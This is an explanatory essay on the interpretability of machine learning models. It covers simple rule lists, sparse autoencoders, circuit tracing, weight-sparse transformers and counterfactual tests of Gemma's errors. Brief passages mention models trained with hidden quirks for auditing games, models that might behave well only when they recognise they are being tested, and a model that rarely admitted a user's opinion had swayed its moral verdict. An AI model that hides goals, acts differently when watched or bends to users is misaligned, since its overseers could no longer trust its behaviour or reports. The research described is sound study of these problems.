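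One possible explanation is that people who could simulate the model anchored on its inflated price, which they had just written down as their guess. Another is that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and warned half of them when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula still corrected the model less when they weren't warned, but the difference was no longer significant among those who were. Anchoring on one's own guess therefore can't be the whole explanation, and distraction fits the results better.

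The participants were lay people using one kind of model for one task, so loan officers might behave differently. The formula also helped the researchers, who designed the odd apartments by looking at the $350,000 coefficient and working out where it would go wrong. They say this would have been harder with a black box. A formula can evidently help someone looking for a model's weaknesses, even if it distracts someone pricing one apartment after another. A bank might do well to study its formula before deployment and flag unusual applications to its loan officers.

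### Rudin's case for simple models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues kept the predictions fixed and changed what people saw, while Rudin focuses on which model to build. For high-stakes decisions such as bail, she argues that developers should build an interpretable model from the start instead of adding explanations to a complicated one. An explanation that perfectly matched the complicated model would be equal to it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't know which cases those are.

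She also points to practical problems. COMPAS, a program courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 factors. If clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. COMPAS doesn't consider the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to add that themselves. Rudin suspects that many don't know this, and they would see the omission if the model were one they could read.

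As an alternative, she presents a rule list that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these conditions holds, and otherwise predicts none:

- The defendant is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The defendant has more than three prior offences.

Anyone can apply this list in seconds, so it is simulatable in both senses. Rudin reports that it raises false alarms and misses arrests about as often as COMPAS does. She adds that standard machine learning methods do about equally well at predicting reoffending. This second comparison matters because experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it alone wouldn't rule out a better complex model.

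CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by reducing errors by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, so CORELS uses mathematical results to discard most of them unseen. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and thinks the effort worthwhile when the stakes are high.

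She also has a general argument for expecting accurate simple models to exist. She defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose accuracy is within a small margin, such as one percentage point, of the best model anyone can find for a set of data. Because limited data aren't enough to show which model is correct, the set may be large and its members may make different predictions. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model.

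There is good evidence that many different models can be about equally accurate. Rudin observes that very different methods often perform alike on the same data. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) reports that models of one interpretable type can have similar accuracy but display quite different patterns. It is less certain that at least one of the equally accurate models will be simple, since even a large set could contain only complicated ones. Rudin says only that this "probably" holds, so the claim needs testing on real data.

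### Comparisons on tables of data

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She mainly means tables of data with meaningful columns, such as income or age. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared six methods on 24 real datasets of this kind. The accuracy score in the table below is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The last column gives the number of pieces a reviewer would have to inspect, such as rules, table cells or the end points of trees.

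| Method | How it predicts | Average score | Average number of pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Adds up many decision trees | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| EBM | Adds up one curve per input, plus some for pairs | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | Adds up many decision trees | 0.908 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | Adds up rules and single inputs | 0.900 | 133 |
| IAIML-R | Adds up short patterns | 0.900 | 140 |
| IAIML-A | Adds up short patterns and combined inputs | 0.898 | 134 |

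The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, resembles the bank's formula with curves in place of straight lines. It stores each curve as a table, so a person can work out a prediction by looking up a value for each input and pair of inputs and adding the values. On average it matches the large collections of trees, which is good evidence for Rudin's view. But nobody could keep 2,278 table cells in mind, so the EBM is at best simulatable in the sense that a person can work out a prediction with a short calculation. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, urges caution in calling models of this type interpretable at all.

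The methods with about 130 to 140 pieces score roughly 0.01 lower, so they rank about one more pair in a hundred wrongly. Krishnamoorthy designed two of these methods, and he counts a table cell and a rule as one piece each, although a rule may contain several conditions. Even the compact models are much larger than a model with three rules. Rudin cites a psychological estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two.

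Averages also hide large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares logistic regression with XGBoost on seven datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716, but on another they scored 0.358 and 0.974. A single decision tree scored 0.932 on the second dataset, so most of the gap there came from using a linear model. However, a tree that accurate may be too big to follow.

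*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) ranked 16 methods on 51 datasets. Boosted trees and neural networks led, the EBM fell in the middle, and linear models came far behind. This is weaker evidence against Rudin than it seems, because the ranking uses Elo ratings, which depend on how often one method beats another. A method that always lost by a tiny margin would rank far below the winner. The order can also change with another measure or other datasets. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the EBM ranks ahead of XGBoost at predicting numerical quantities after a larger model has helped select which pairs of inputs the EBM should combine.

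Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, and their results show that the choice among them matters. The EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes. A bank that finds logistic regression inaccurate therefore hasn't shown that it needs a black box. The study didn't test black boxes, so its results don't measure any loss of accuracy from using interpretable methods instead.

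For tables of data, Rudin is largely right if additive models like the EBM count as interpretable. If a person must be able to follow the whole model, the loss of accuracy is usually small but sometimes severe. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. That seems more useful than any general rule about the trade-off, since the gap in accuracy varies so much between datasets.

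### Images and language

Rudin accepts that the choice of method matters much more for images and speech, where the inputs are pixels or sound recordings. A person learns nothing from a rule about one pixel, and using fewer pixels doesn't help. Language is at least as difficult. Nobody has written a formula with a few dozen terms that can translate a paragraph or answer questions about it, and the models that can would take a person centuries to work through.

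For images, Rudin changes what counts as interpretable. She describes a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It adds up the weighted similarities to choose a species, and is about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues derived it from. A person can follow the comparisons and the final sum, but the similarities come from a deep network that nobody can simulate, so the person can follow only part of the model.

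## Knowing what each part of the model does

Nobody can work through a deep network's whole calculation, but a person might still understand it one part at a time. Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A decision tree can meet this requirement if each question is in plain words, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. In a linear model, each parameter can stand for the strength of the association between an input and the outcome. Lipton warns that such associations are fragile, because the one between vaccination and flu, for example, can change when someone adds or removes a different input.

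### A weight that changes sign

Suppose a clinic has these records on 200 people:

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 16 of 80 caught flu (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Young | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 17 of 100 (17%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |

Vaccinated people caught flu less often in both age groups but more often overall, because 80 of the 100 vaccinated people were old, and old people catch flu more often. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

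If the clinic fits a linear model with vaccination as the only input, the best fit is:

flu risk = 0.14 + 0.03 × vaccinated

where "vaccinated" is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If it adds age, the best fit becomes:

flu risk = 0.105 + 0.175 × old − 0.075 × vaccinated

The weight on vaccination has changed sign, although the records are the same. Both formulas are correct. The 0.03 is the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people overall, and the −0.075 is the difference between those in the same age group. The first formula is the right one for guessing which of two strangers of unknown age had flu. But a doctor who mistook 0.03 for the vaccine's effect would advise patients against it.

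Even −0.075 is an average, since the difference is 10 percentage points among the old and 5 among the young. The clinic can account for this by adding a third input, which is 1 only for people who are both old and vaccinated. The weight on "vaccinated" then becomes −0.05, its third value from the same 200 records, because it now describes only the young.

The bank's formula has the same weakness. The 0.8 points it deducts for each late payment reflect a comparison of applicants with equal incomes and debt ratios. If the bank added years in the current job and retrained the formula, the 0.8 could shrink or even change sign. The rationale for a past refusal would still hold, because two late payments did take 1.6 points off that applicant's score, but any general claim about how much late payments matter would not. Creel observes that Lipton doesn't specify what kind of explanation a part must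 have. The choice matters a lot here, because it is easy to explain what a weight does inside a linear model and much harder to explain what it shows about borrowers or vaccines.

### Why single units seldom have one meaning

It is usually unclear what each part of a neural network does. The most natural parts to consider are its units, also called neurons. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. If each unit had a high activation only for text about one subject, such as basketball or Texas, a person could label them all and read the network like a very long formula.

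*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, explains that this rarely works because units in language models often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept over many of them.

A hypothetical layer with two units shows how this can work. Its activations are (1, 0) for basketball, (−0.5, 0.87) for Texas and (−0.5, −0.87) for poetry. Drawn as arrows, the three pairs have equal length and are spaced at equal angles. To test for a concept, a later layer can multiply each activation by the matching number in that concept's pair and add the results. The test for basketball gives 1 when the text is about basketball and −0.5 when it is about Texas or poetry. So the network can tell three concepts apart with two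 units, provided they seldom occur together. If all three occurred at once, the activations would cancel to zero. A person who looked only at the first unit would see it respond to all three concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the activations of one layer and rewrites them as a much longer list of numbers, called features, of which only a few may differ from zero at a time. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the two steps. If h is the list of activations, the features z and the reconstruction ĥ are:

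z = f(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = g(W₂z + b₂)

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are parameters that training sets, while f and g are simple functions. The language model itself stays unchanged. *Position* (2025), which argues for using the method to discover unknown concepts, describes a common training objective that adds a penalty on the size of the features:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features, whose size is set by λ. Without the second term, training would not favour a readable answer. In the example with two units, one unit of Texas reconstructs (−0.5, 0.87) exactly, but so does one of basketball plus two of Texas plus one of poetry. The penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first.

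Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, or by changing it and watching what the model does. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application of sparse autoencoders to language models, reports that the features are easier to interpret than the parts other methods find. It also describes the ambitious hope that a complete list of a model's features could guarantee that the model will not act dangerously, such as by deceiving people.

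Later tests show that a plausible label and a good reconstruction are weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's own working parts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. On activations from real models, the researchers compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that had important parts fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and their features worked about as well for editing the model's behaviour. These results don't prove that the features from ordinary training are meaningless.

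Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", but found no feature that was active in all of them. Larger sets of features made the problem worse.

### From features to circuits

Explaining a calculation requires knowing how the parts affect each other, as well as what they are. A circuit is a group of connected parts that together produce some behaviour. To find circuits, Ameisen and colleagues used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer.

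Most language models are transformers, which have layers that process information at each word and attention layers that move information between words. The researchers replaced the layers that process each word with transcoders and left the attention layers unchanged. They tested this on a small 18-layer research model, excluding the easiest predictions. The modified model predicted the same next word or word piece as the original in about 50% of the remaining cases.

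Half is too few for a faithful copy, so for each prompt, the researchers add the missing amounts back as error terms that nobody can interpret. They also hold the attention pattern fixed. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original output, and each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features. Each contribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection. The researchers draw the features as points and the contributions as arrows, then remove the points and arrows that have little influence on the answer. On their default settings, the pruned graph has about a tenth as many points and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

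Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this one.

Since the diagram describes a modified model, the researchers checked it with experiments on the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step was real, because a model that had merely memorised the sentence would not be expected to give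 that answer.

The results for arithmetic were less clear. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one set of features that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit, which together gave 95. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the last digit came from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers also mislabelled some features at first. They thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, when it actually detected a 6 and a 9 to be added, and they noticed the mistake only because they could test every two-digit addition. They can't test every possible case of a refusal or moral judgment.

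Across many features, the diagrams' predictions of a feature's influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching it off. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse in later layers. The diagrams also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain how those patterns arise. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the diagram traced its answer "B" to a feature for words following "(B)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that happened in the attention layers.

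Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are among these successes, and they say that even in those they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### Networks with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a network whose parts are easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest parameters, or weights, and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections per unit, a model is less able to spread a concept over many units.

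The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when the other parts of the model were fixed at their average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

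The circuit for quotation marks needs only 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single mark. Later, an attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type, and the model writes the matching mark. A person can state what every step means, which is about as close to decomposability as anyone has come in a language model.

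A second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Longer text lowers the average. Two opening brackets in ten pieces of text give 0.2, but in 100 pieces they give only 0.02, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in ten. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also made it write two brackets where one was correct by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. The long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

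These predictions are the most persuasive check in the study, because they concerned new inputs and came true in the complete model. The researchers also fixed everything outside each circuit at its average, and the model could still do the task. When they removed the circuit instead, the model did much worse. They concede that fixing parts at their averages is an imperfect test of whether a circuit is what the model uses.

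Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve both, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. They hand-picked the three circuits they studied because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

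Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to extend the benefits to ordinary models. They trained a sparse model together with translators between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark and translated that change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons in Python had a weaker effect.

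*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights, as Lipton's definition literally requires. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. The zero weights need no explanation, so counting them as well, a large share of all the parameters is accounted for. But the same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so its explanation may depend on the task, much as the vaccination weight depended on age.

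### Whether reading activations helps to predict behaviour

People usually have less basic questions than how a model closes quotation marks, such as why a chatbot gave a strange answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help answer such questions. They used counterfactual simulation, counting a tool as helpful if it improved predictions of how the model would respond to an edited prompt.

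They first needed strange answers with known causes, and built a program called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find them. CHIVE runs a language model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most from real conversations with chatbots. A second model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. An investigating model then lists possible causes, edits the prompt to test each one, and measures how often the behaviour occurs in 30 new answers. It typically runs 10 to 15 of these experiments. A judge model then scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

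In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was prompted to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies "max" by a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, rounds the result down, and adds "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, for example as 2 to 9. When the investigator changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 answers.

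Further experiments ruled out other causes, and Gemma evidently relied more on the names than on the arithmetic. It made the error just as often when the function appeared without the rest of the script. With the names "upper" and "lower", it made the error in about 57% of answers. Even with a comment explaining what the parameters did, it was wrong about 73% of the time.

The researchers turned experiments like these into claims that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the labels clear, they counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. A predicting model read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools, up to five times per claim:

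- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features, each with a label.

The table shows results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor ranks a random true claim above a random false one.

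| What the predicting model could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predicting models, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also didn't help Opus predict a second target, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Allowing more queries made no difference, nor did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 tried to find better prompts and settings.

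This is partly because the tools described the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. When the researchers checked the natural-language autoencoder on 479 claims whose edit did change the behaviour, its output explicitly stated the causal link for only three (0.6%). Looser hints were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

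Sometimes the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. In one conversation, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma chose "xqc", copying it from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen him for his fame and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

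### Why the same tools did well in earlier tests

These tools had proved useful in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and then see whether an auditor can find it. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools work better there because training can leave the cause active inside the model even when it appears nowhere in the conversation. If a model has been trained to keep a secret word, for example, an auditor only has to look for a word that is out of place. The cause of Gemma's error was already visible in the prompt. The predictor needed to know that the parameter names produced the error, and seeing that the model had represented the names didn't show that.

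The researchers describe several limits to the result. Anyone who can run the model can try the edit, so their test is a proxy for harder questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Some of the effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so the best possible score is unknown. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. The test therefore excluded the kind of intervention that confirmed the step from Dallas to Texas. It also didn't cover methods that examine weights or circuits, where the causal link may be easier to find. The result is a serious negative finding for the three tools tested, but weaker evidence about interpretability research in general.

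Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train models to predict their own behaviour. After each response, the model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether renaming the parameters would have changed that response. Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B both improved substantially on new cases, including cases from a different source of prompts, and came close to the performance of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. They also improved on questions in which a hint had influenced their answer, although their training had not included this kind of test. But the larger model still tended to answer no. When a user's stated opinion had changed its verdict on a moral dispute, it recognised this only 11% of the time.

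To test whether a model can predict itself using information about its own workings that outsiders lack, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen, and then both on the same data about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Both had apparently learned general patterns in the target's behavior, which an outsider can learn equally well.

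When models were trained to explain their behaviour in free text, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the confident, specific statements in them were often wrong.

### Which algorithm the parts carry out

Functional transparency is Creel's term for knowledge of the algorithm that a network's parts carry out. A person can know the parts and still lack this knowledge. Creel argues that a map of a deep network's units would be insufficient, because the units are tiny, simple and numerous.

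In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey (2024) apply her terms to mathematics. In 1977, Appel and Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The program had to check 1,834 cases, far too many to verify by hand, but they knew exactly how it checked each one. If a neural network gave the same results, mathematicians could inspect every weight, and might even know which case the network was processing, without knowing how it reached its result. Duede and Davey call access to the weights a "numerically trivial" kind of transparency.

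Features and circuits are more informative than raw weights, but they may not single out one algorithm either. For example, a system could determine whether exactly one of two statements is true by checking that at least one is true and that they aren't both true. It could also check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods give the same outputs, and where a network's parts overlap, its insides may fit both descriptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks that had learned logical rules and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. In all cases, several explanations passed the field's own tests. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit admitted different interpretations, and several algorithms matched the causal structure of the same network. Larger networks might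 allow fewer explanations, but nobody can list all the candidates to check.

The field doesn't yet have an agreed standard for choosing between candidate interpretations. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that there is no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They propose a more modest test, which checks whether two networks share an interpretation without requiring anyone to state it.

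Studying a model's parts can sometimes reveal its algorithm, as it did for the bracket counter. Gao and colleagues knew that the model averages a signal and compares it with a threshold, which let them predict errors they had not yet seen. In Creel's terms, they had functional transparency for one task in a small model. The investigators of Gemma's mistake about randomNum found its cause by editing the prompt, without identifying any part of the network. They could predict the effect of changing the names, but they didn't know which algorithm turned those names into a wrong answer.

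## Knowing how the model was trained and run

Studying a network's parts can show what training produced, but not why. Sometimes nobody knows why, not even engineers with all the code and data. In other cases, the developer knows what went into the model but hasn't told anyone else. Better documentation would help only in the second kind of case.

### Training with a guaranteed result

Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean understanding the training procedure. Two models, each with a single parameter w, illustrate this. Both train on one record, with input 1 and correct output 1. The one-step model multiplies its input by w, so its squared error is (w − 1)². The two-step model multiplies its input by w twice, like a network with two layers, so its squared error is (w² − 1)².

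Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, works out the slope of the error at the current w and moves w downhill. A number called the learning rate sets how far it moves. With a learning rate of 0.1, the updates are:

one-step model: new w = w − 0.1 × 2(w − 1)

two-step model: new w = w − 0.1 × 4w(w² − 1)

In the one-step model, every update removes a fifth of the distance between w and 1. If w starts at 6, it moves to 5, 4.2 and then 3.56, and it approaches 1 from any other starting value too. After n updates, the remaining distance is 0.8ⁿ times the original distance, so anyone can calculate the result of the thousandth update without computing the 999 before it. A similar proof works for any learning rate between 0 and 1.

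The two-step model has no such guarantee. If w starts at 0.1, it rises to 0.14, then 0.19, and reaches 0.994 after ten updates. If it starts at −0.1, it takes the same steps with the sign reversed and approaches −1. If it starts at exactly 0, it never moves, because the slope there is zero, even though the model's output is wrong. If it starts at 3, it overshoots to −6.6, then to about 106, and never settles.

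In this case it doesn't matter whether training ends at 1 or −1, since w² is the same and so are all the model's predictions. In a larger network, two end points can fit the training data equally well but lead to different predictions for new cases.

The error of the bank's formula has a single valley, like the one-step model's. With a suitable learning rate, training reaches the same values for the four parameters from any start, as long as no input duplicates the others and no formula perfectly separates the repaid loans from the defaults. A neural network's error usually has many valleys. Drawing the two-step model's error curve shows where each start leads, but a surface with more than 131,072 dimensions can't be drawn.

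### Why neural networks are harder to follow

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl compare the training of networks with complex natural systems such as the weather. They trace learning opacity to the initial weights, feedback during training, and the training data.

Stein and Raidl use a model from population biology to show how a small change in starting values can lead to a very different result. If each generation's population is 4 × p × (1 − p), where p is the previous generation's population, a start of 0.51 leads to 0.530 after ten generations, while a start of 0.52 leads to 0.996. Neural networks start from random weights, which the computer draws from a distribution that engineers choose. Stein and Raidl cite experiments by Glorot and Bengio in which changing only the parameters of that distribution altered a network's error rate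 on new cases by up to about 12 percentage points. Kaiming He and colleagues found a network that learned when its weights were drawn from one distribution but didn't learn at all when they were drawn from another.

One known mechanism is saturation. Many networks pass each unit's total through a function called tanh, whose curve flattens as the total moves away from 0. The slope is 1 at 0 and about 0.01 at 3, so a weight feeding a unit whose total is 3 changes about a hundredth as fast as it would at 0, other things being equal. If many units start out on the flat part of the curve, training may stall.

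Stein and Raidl concede that whether this is sensitivity depends on what counts as a small change. Altering the distribution of initial weights changes them all at once, a much bigger intervention than moving one number from 0.51 to 0.52. But the experiments do support their more practical point that even experts can seldom predict the effect of a given choice. Engineers have few principled guidelines for choosing initial weights, so they often have to guess.

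Feedback arises because each weight's update depends on all the others. Suppose the two-step model has separate weights for its two steps, a and b, so that its error is (ab − 1)². The slope for a is 2b(ab − 1). If a is 0.1, the next update raises it by 0.32 when b is 2, but by only about 0.02 when b is also 0.1. The new value of a then affects the next update of b, which in turn affects a. In a realistic network this happens among millions of weights or more, and researchers have struggled to find any useful formula for the result, let alone one as simple as 0.8ⁿ.

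Researchers therefore train networks and generalise from what they observe. Stein and Raidl point to known weaknesses in this work, such as poorly defined concepts and experiments that favour the result the researchers want to show. Some findings have failed to replicate. These researchers do have an advantage over meteorologists, who can never measure the atmosphere exactly. With the code, data and settings, they have a complete and accurate description of the training and can run it again, but they can't use that description to anticipate what will happen.

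Both the content and the order of the training data affect the trained model. In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise shapes, starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then moving to more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. How well the network did on new shapes depended on when they made the switch. Koh and Liang altered a single training image so slightly that people couldn't see the change, and the retrained model reversed its predictions on 16 of 30 test images. They had searched for a change that would do this, so ordinary errors in the data may be less harmful. But the result shows that inspecting the data by eye can miss details that change the model's predictions.

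### Whether learning opacity is permanent

Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity can't be removed. A network that didn't respond to its training data couldn't learn, and gradient descent can't adjust a weight sensibly without taking the others into account. Removing these dependencies would require a different way of learning. They conclude that reducing opacity "might be a pipe dream" unless developers build interpretable models from the start.

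The properties may well be essential, but training that has them could still be understood. The two-step model is sensitive to its starting point, and a little algebra explains why. Stein and Raidl also discuss predators and prey. Two equations describe how the populations rise and fall, although nobody can calculate what will happen to each animal. They suggest looking for similarly coarse descriptions of training. Such a description might explain grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its training data suddenly begins to get new cases right. Their argument is stronger against explaining how each weight got its value than against understanding training at all.

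In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. Whoever deploys a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose, and others can examine the goals, assumptions and tests behind that decision. He imagines a credit model that associates good clothes with creditworthiness. The correlation may be strong, but wearing good clothes doesn't make anybody creditworthy, so a proper review would reject the model. The reviewers would need to discover that the model relied on clothing, but not how gradient descent had arrived at its weights.

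Kroll's view is compatible with Stein and Raidl's, because a bank can give good reasons for its choice of data and tests without understanding why training converged. But Kroll's proposal depends on developers making these choices carefully and writing them down, and he admits that poorly documented development is remarkably common.

### Tracing an output to training examples

Researchers who can't explain the training as a whole can sometimes find out which examples affected an output. The direct way is to delete an example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. For example, a crude lending model might give every applicant the same probability of repayment, chosen to minimise squared error. If it trains on four repaid loans and one default, it predicts 0.8. Deleting the default and retraining raises the prediction to 1.

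Testing every one of the 396,000 or so LendingClub loans like this would take as many training runs. Koh and Liang's method, influence functions, estimates the change without retraining. For a model with one parameter, the estimate is:

change = (slope of the deleted record's error ÷ curvature of the average error) ÷ number of records

In the example, the slope is 2 × (0.8 − 0) = 1.6 and the curvature is 2, so the estimate is 1.6 ÷ 2 ÷ 5 = 0.16, somewhat below the true 0.2. The estimate becomes more accurate with more data. With 100 loans, 20 of them defaults, the estimated change from deleting one default is 0.0080 and the true change is 0.0081.

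The calculation assumes that retraining would end close to the original parameters. That is reasonable for the bank's formula, but retraining a neural network might lead to quite different parameters, and the estimate would then describe a model that retraining would never produce. Even an accurate estimate identifies only the training examples that mattered. An applicant who learned that another borrower's old default had lowered her score still wouldn't know whether the model had learned from his debts or from his postcode.

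Some flaws in a dataset can't be traced to any single example. Creel describes how Google researchers started with an image of random noise and gradually altered it until a network classified it as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures contained pieces of arms as well as weights. The researchers inferred that the network might never have been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. They would have been unlikely to notice this from the network's correct answers.

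Outsiders usually lack the training data and can recover much less. Islam and Zaman (2026) note in *What Carries Forward?* that people have extracted training examples from the outputs of language models, including some that contain personal information. If a model reproduces a long passage word for word, that is good evidence that the passage was in its training data. Failing to extract a passage is only weak evidence that it was absent, and neither result shows how the passage affected the model's other answers.

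### What happened on one occasion

A trained model can also go wrong while it is running. Creel uses the term "run transparency" for knowledge of what happened in one actual run. This knowledge matters most when the algorithm and the code are both correct.

One of her cases is about telescopes that balloons carry high into the atmosphere to measure radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmic rays strike the electronics and flip bits, the ones and zeros that store each number, causing errors that nobody could find by reading the program. In four bits, for example, 0101 stands for 5, and flipping the first bit turns it into 1101, or 13.

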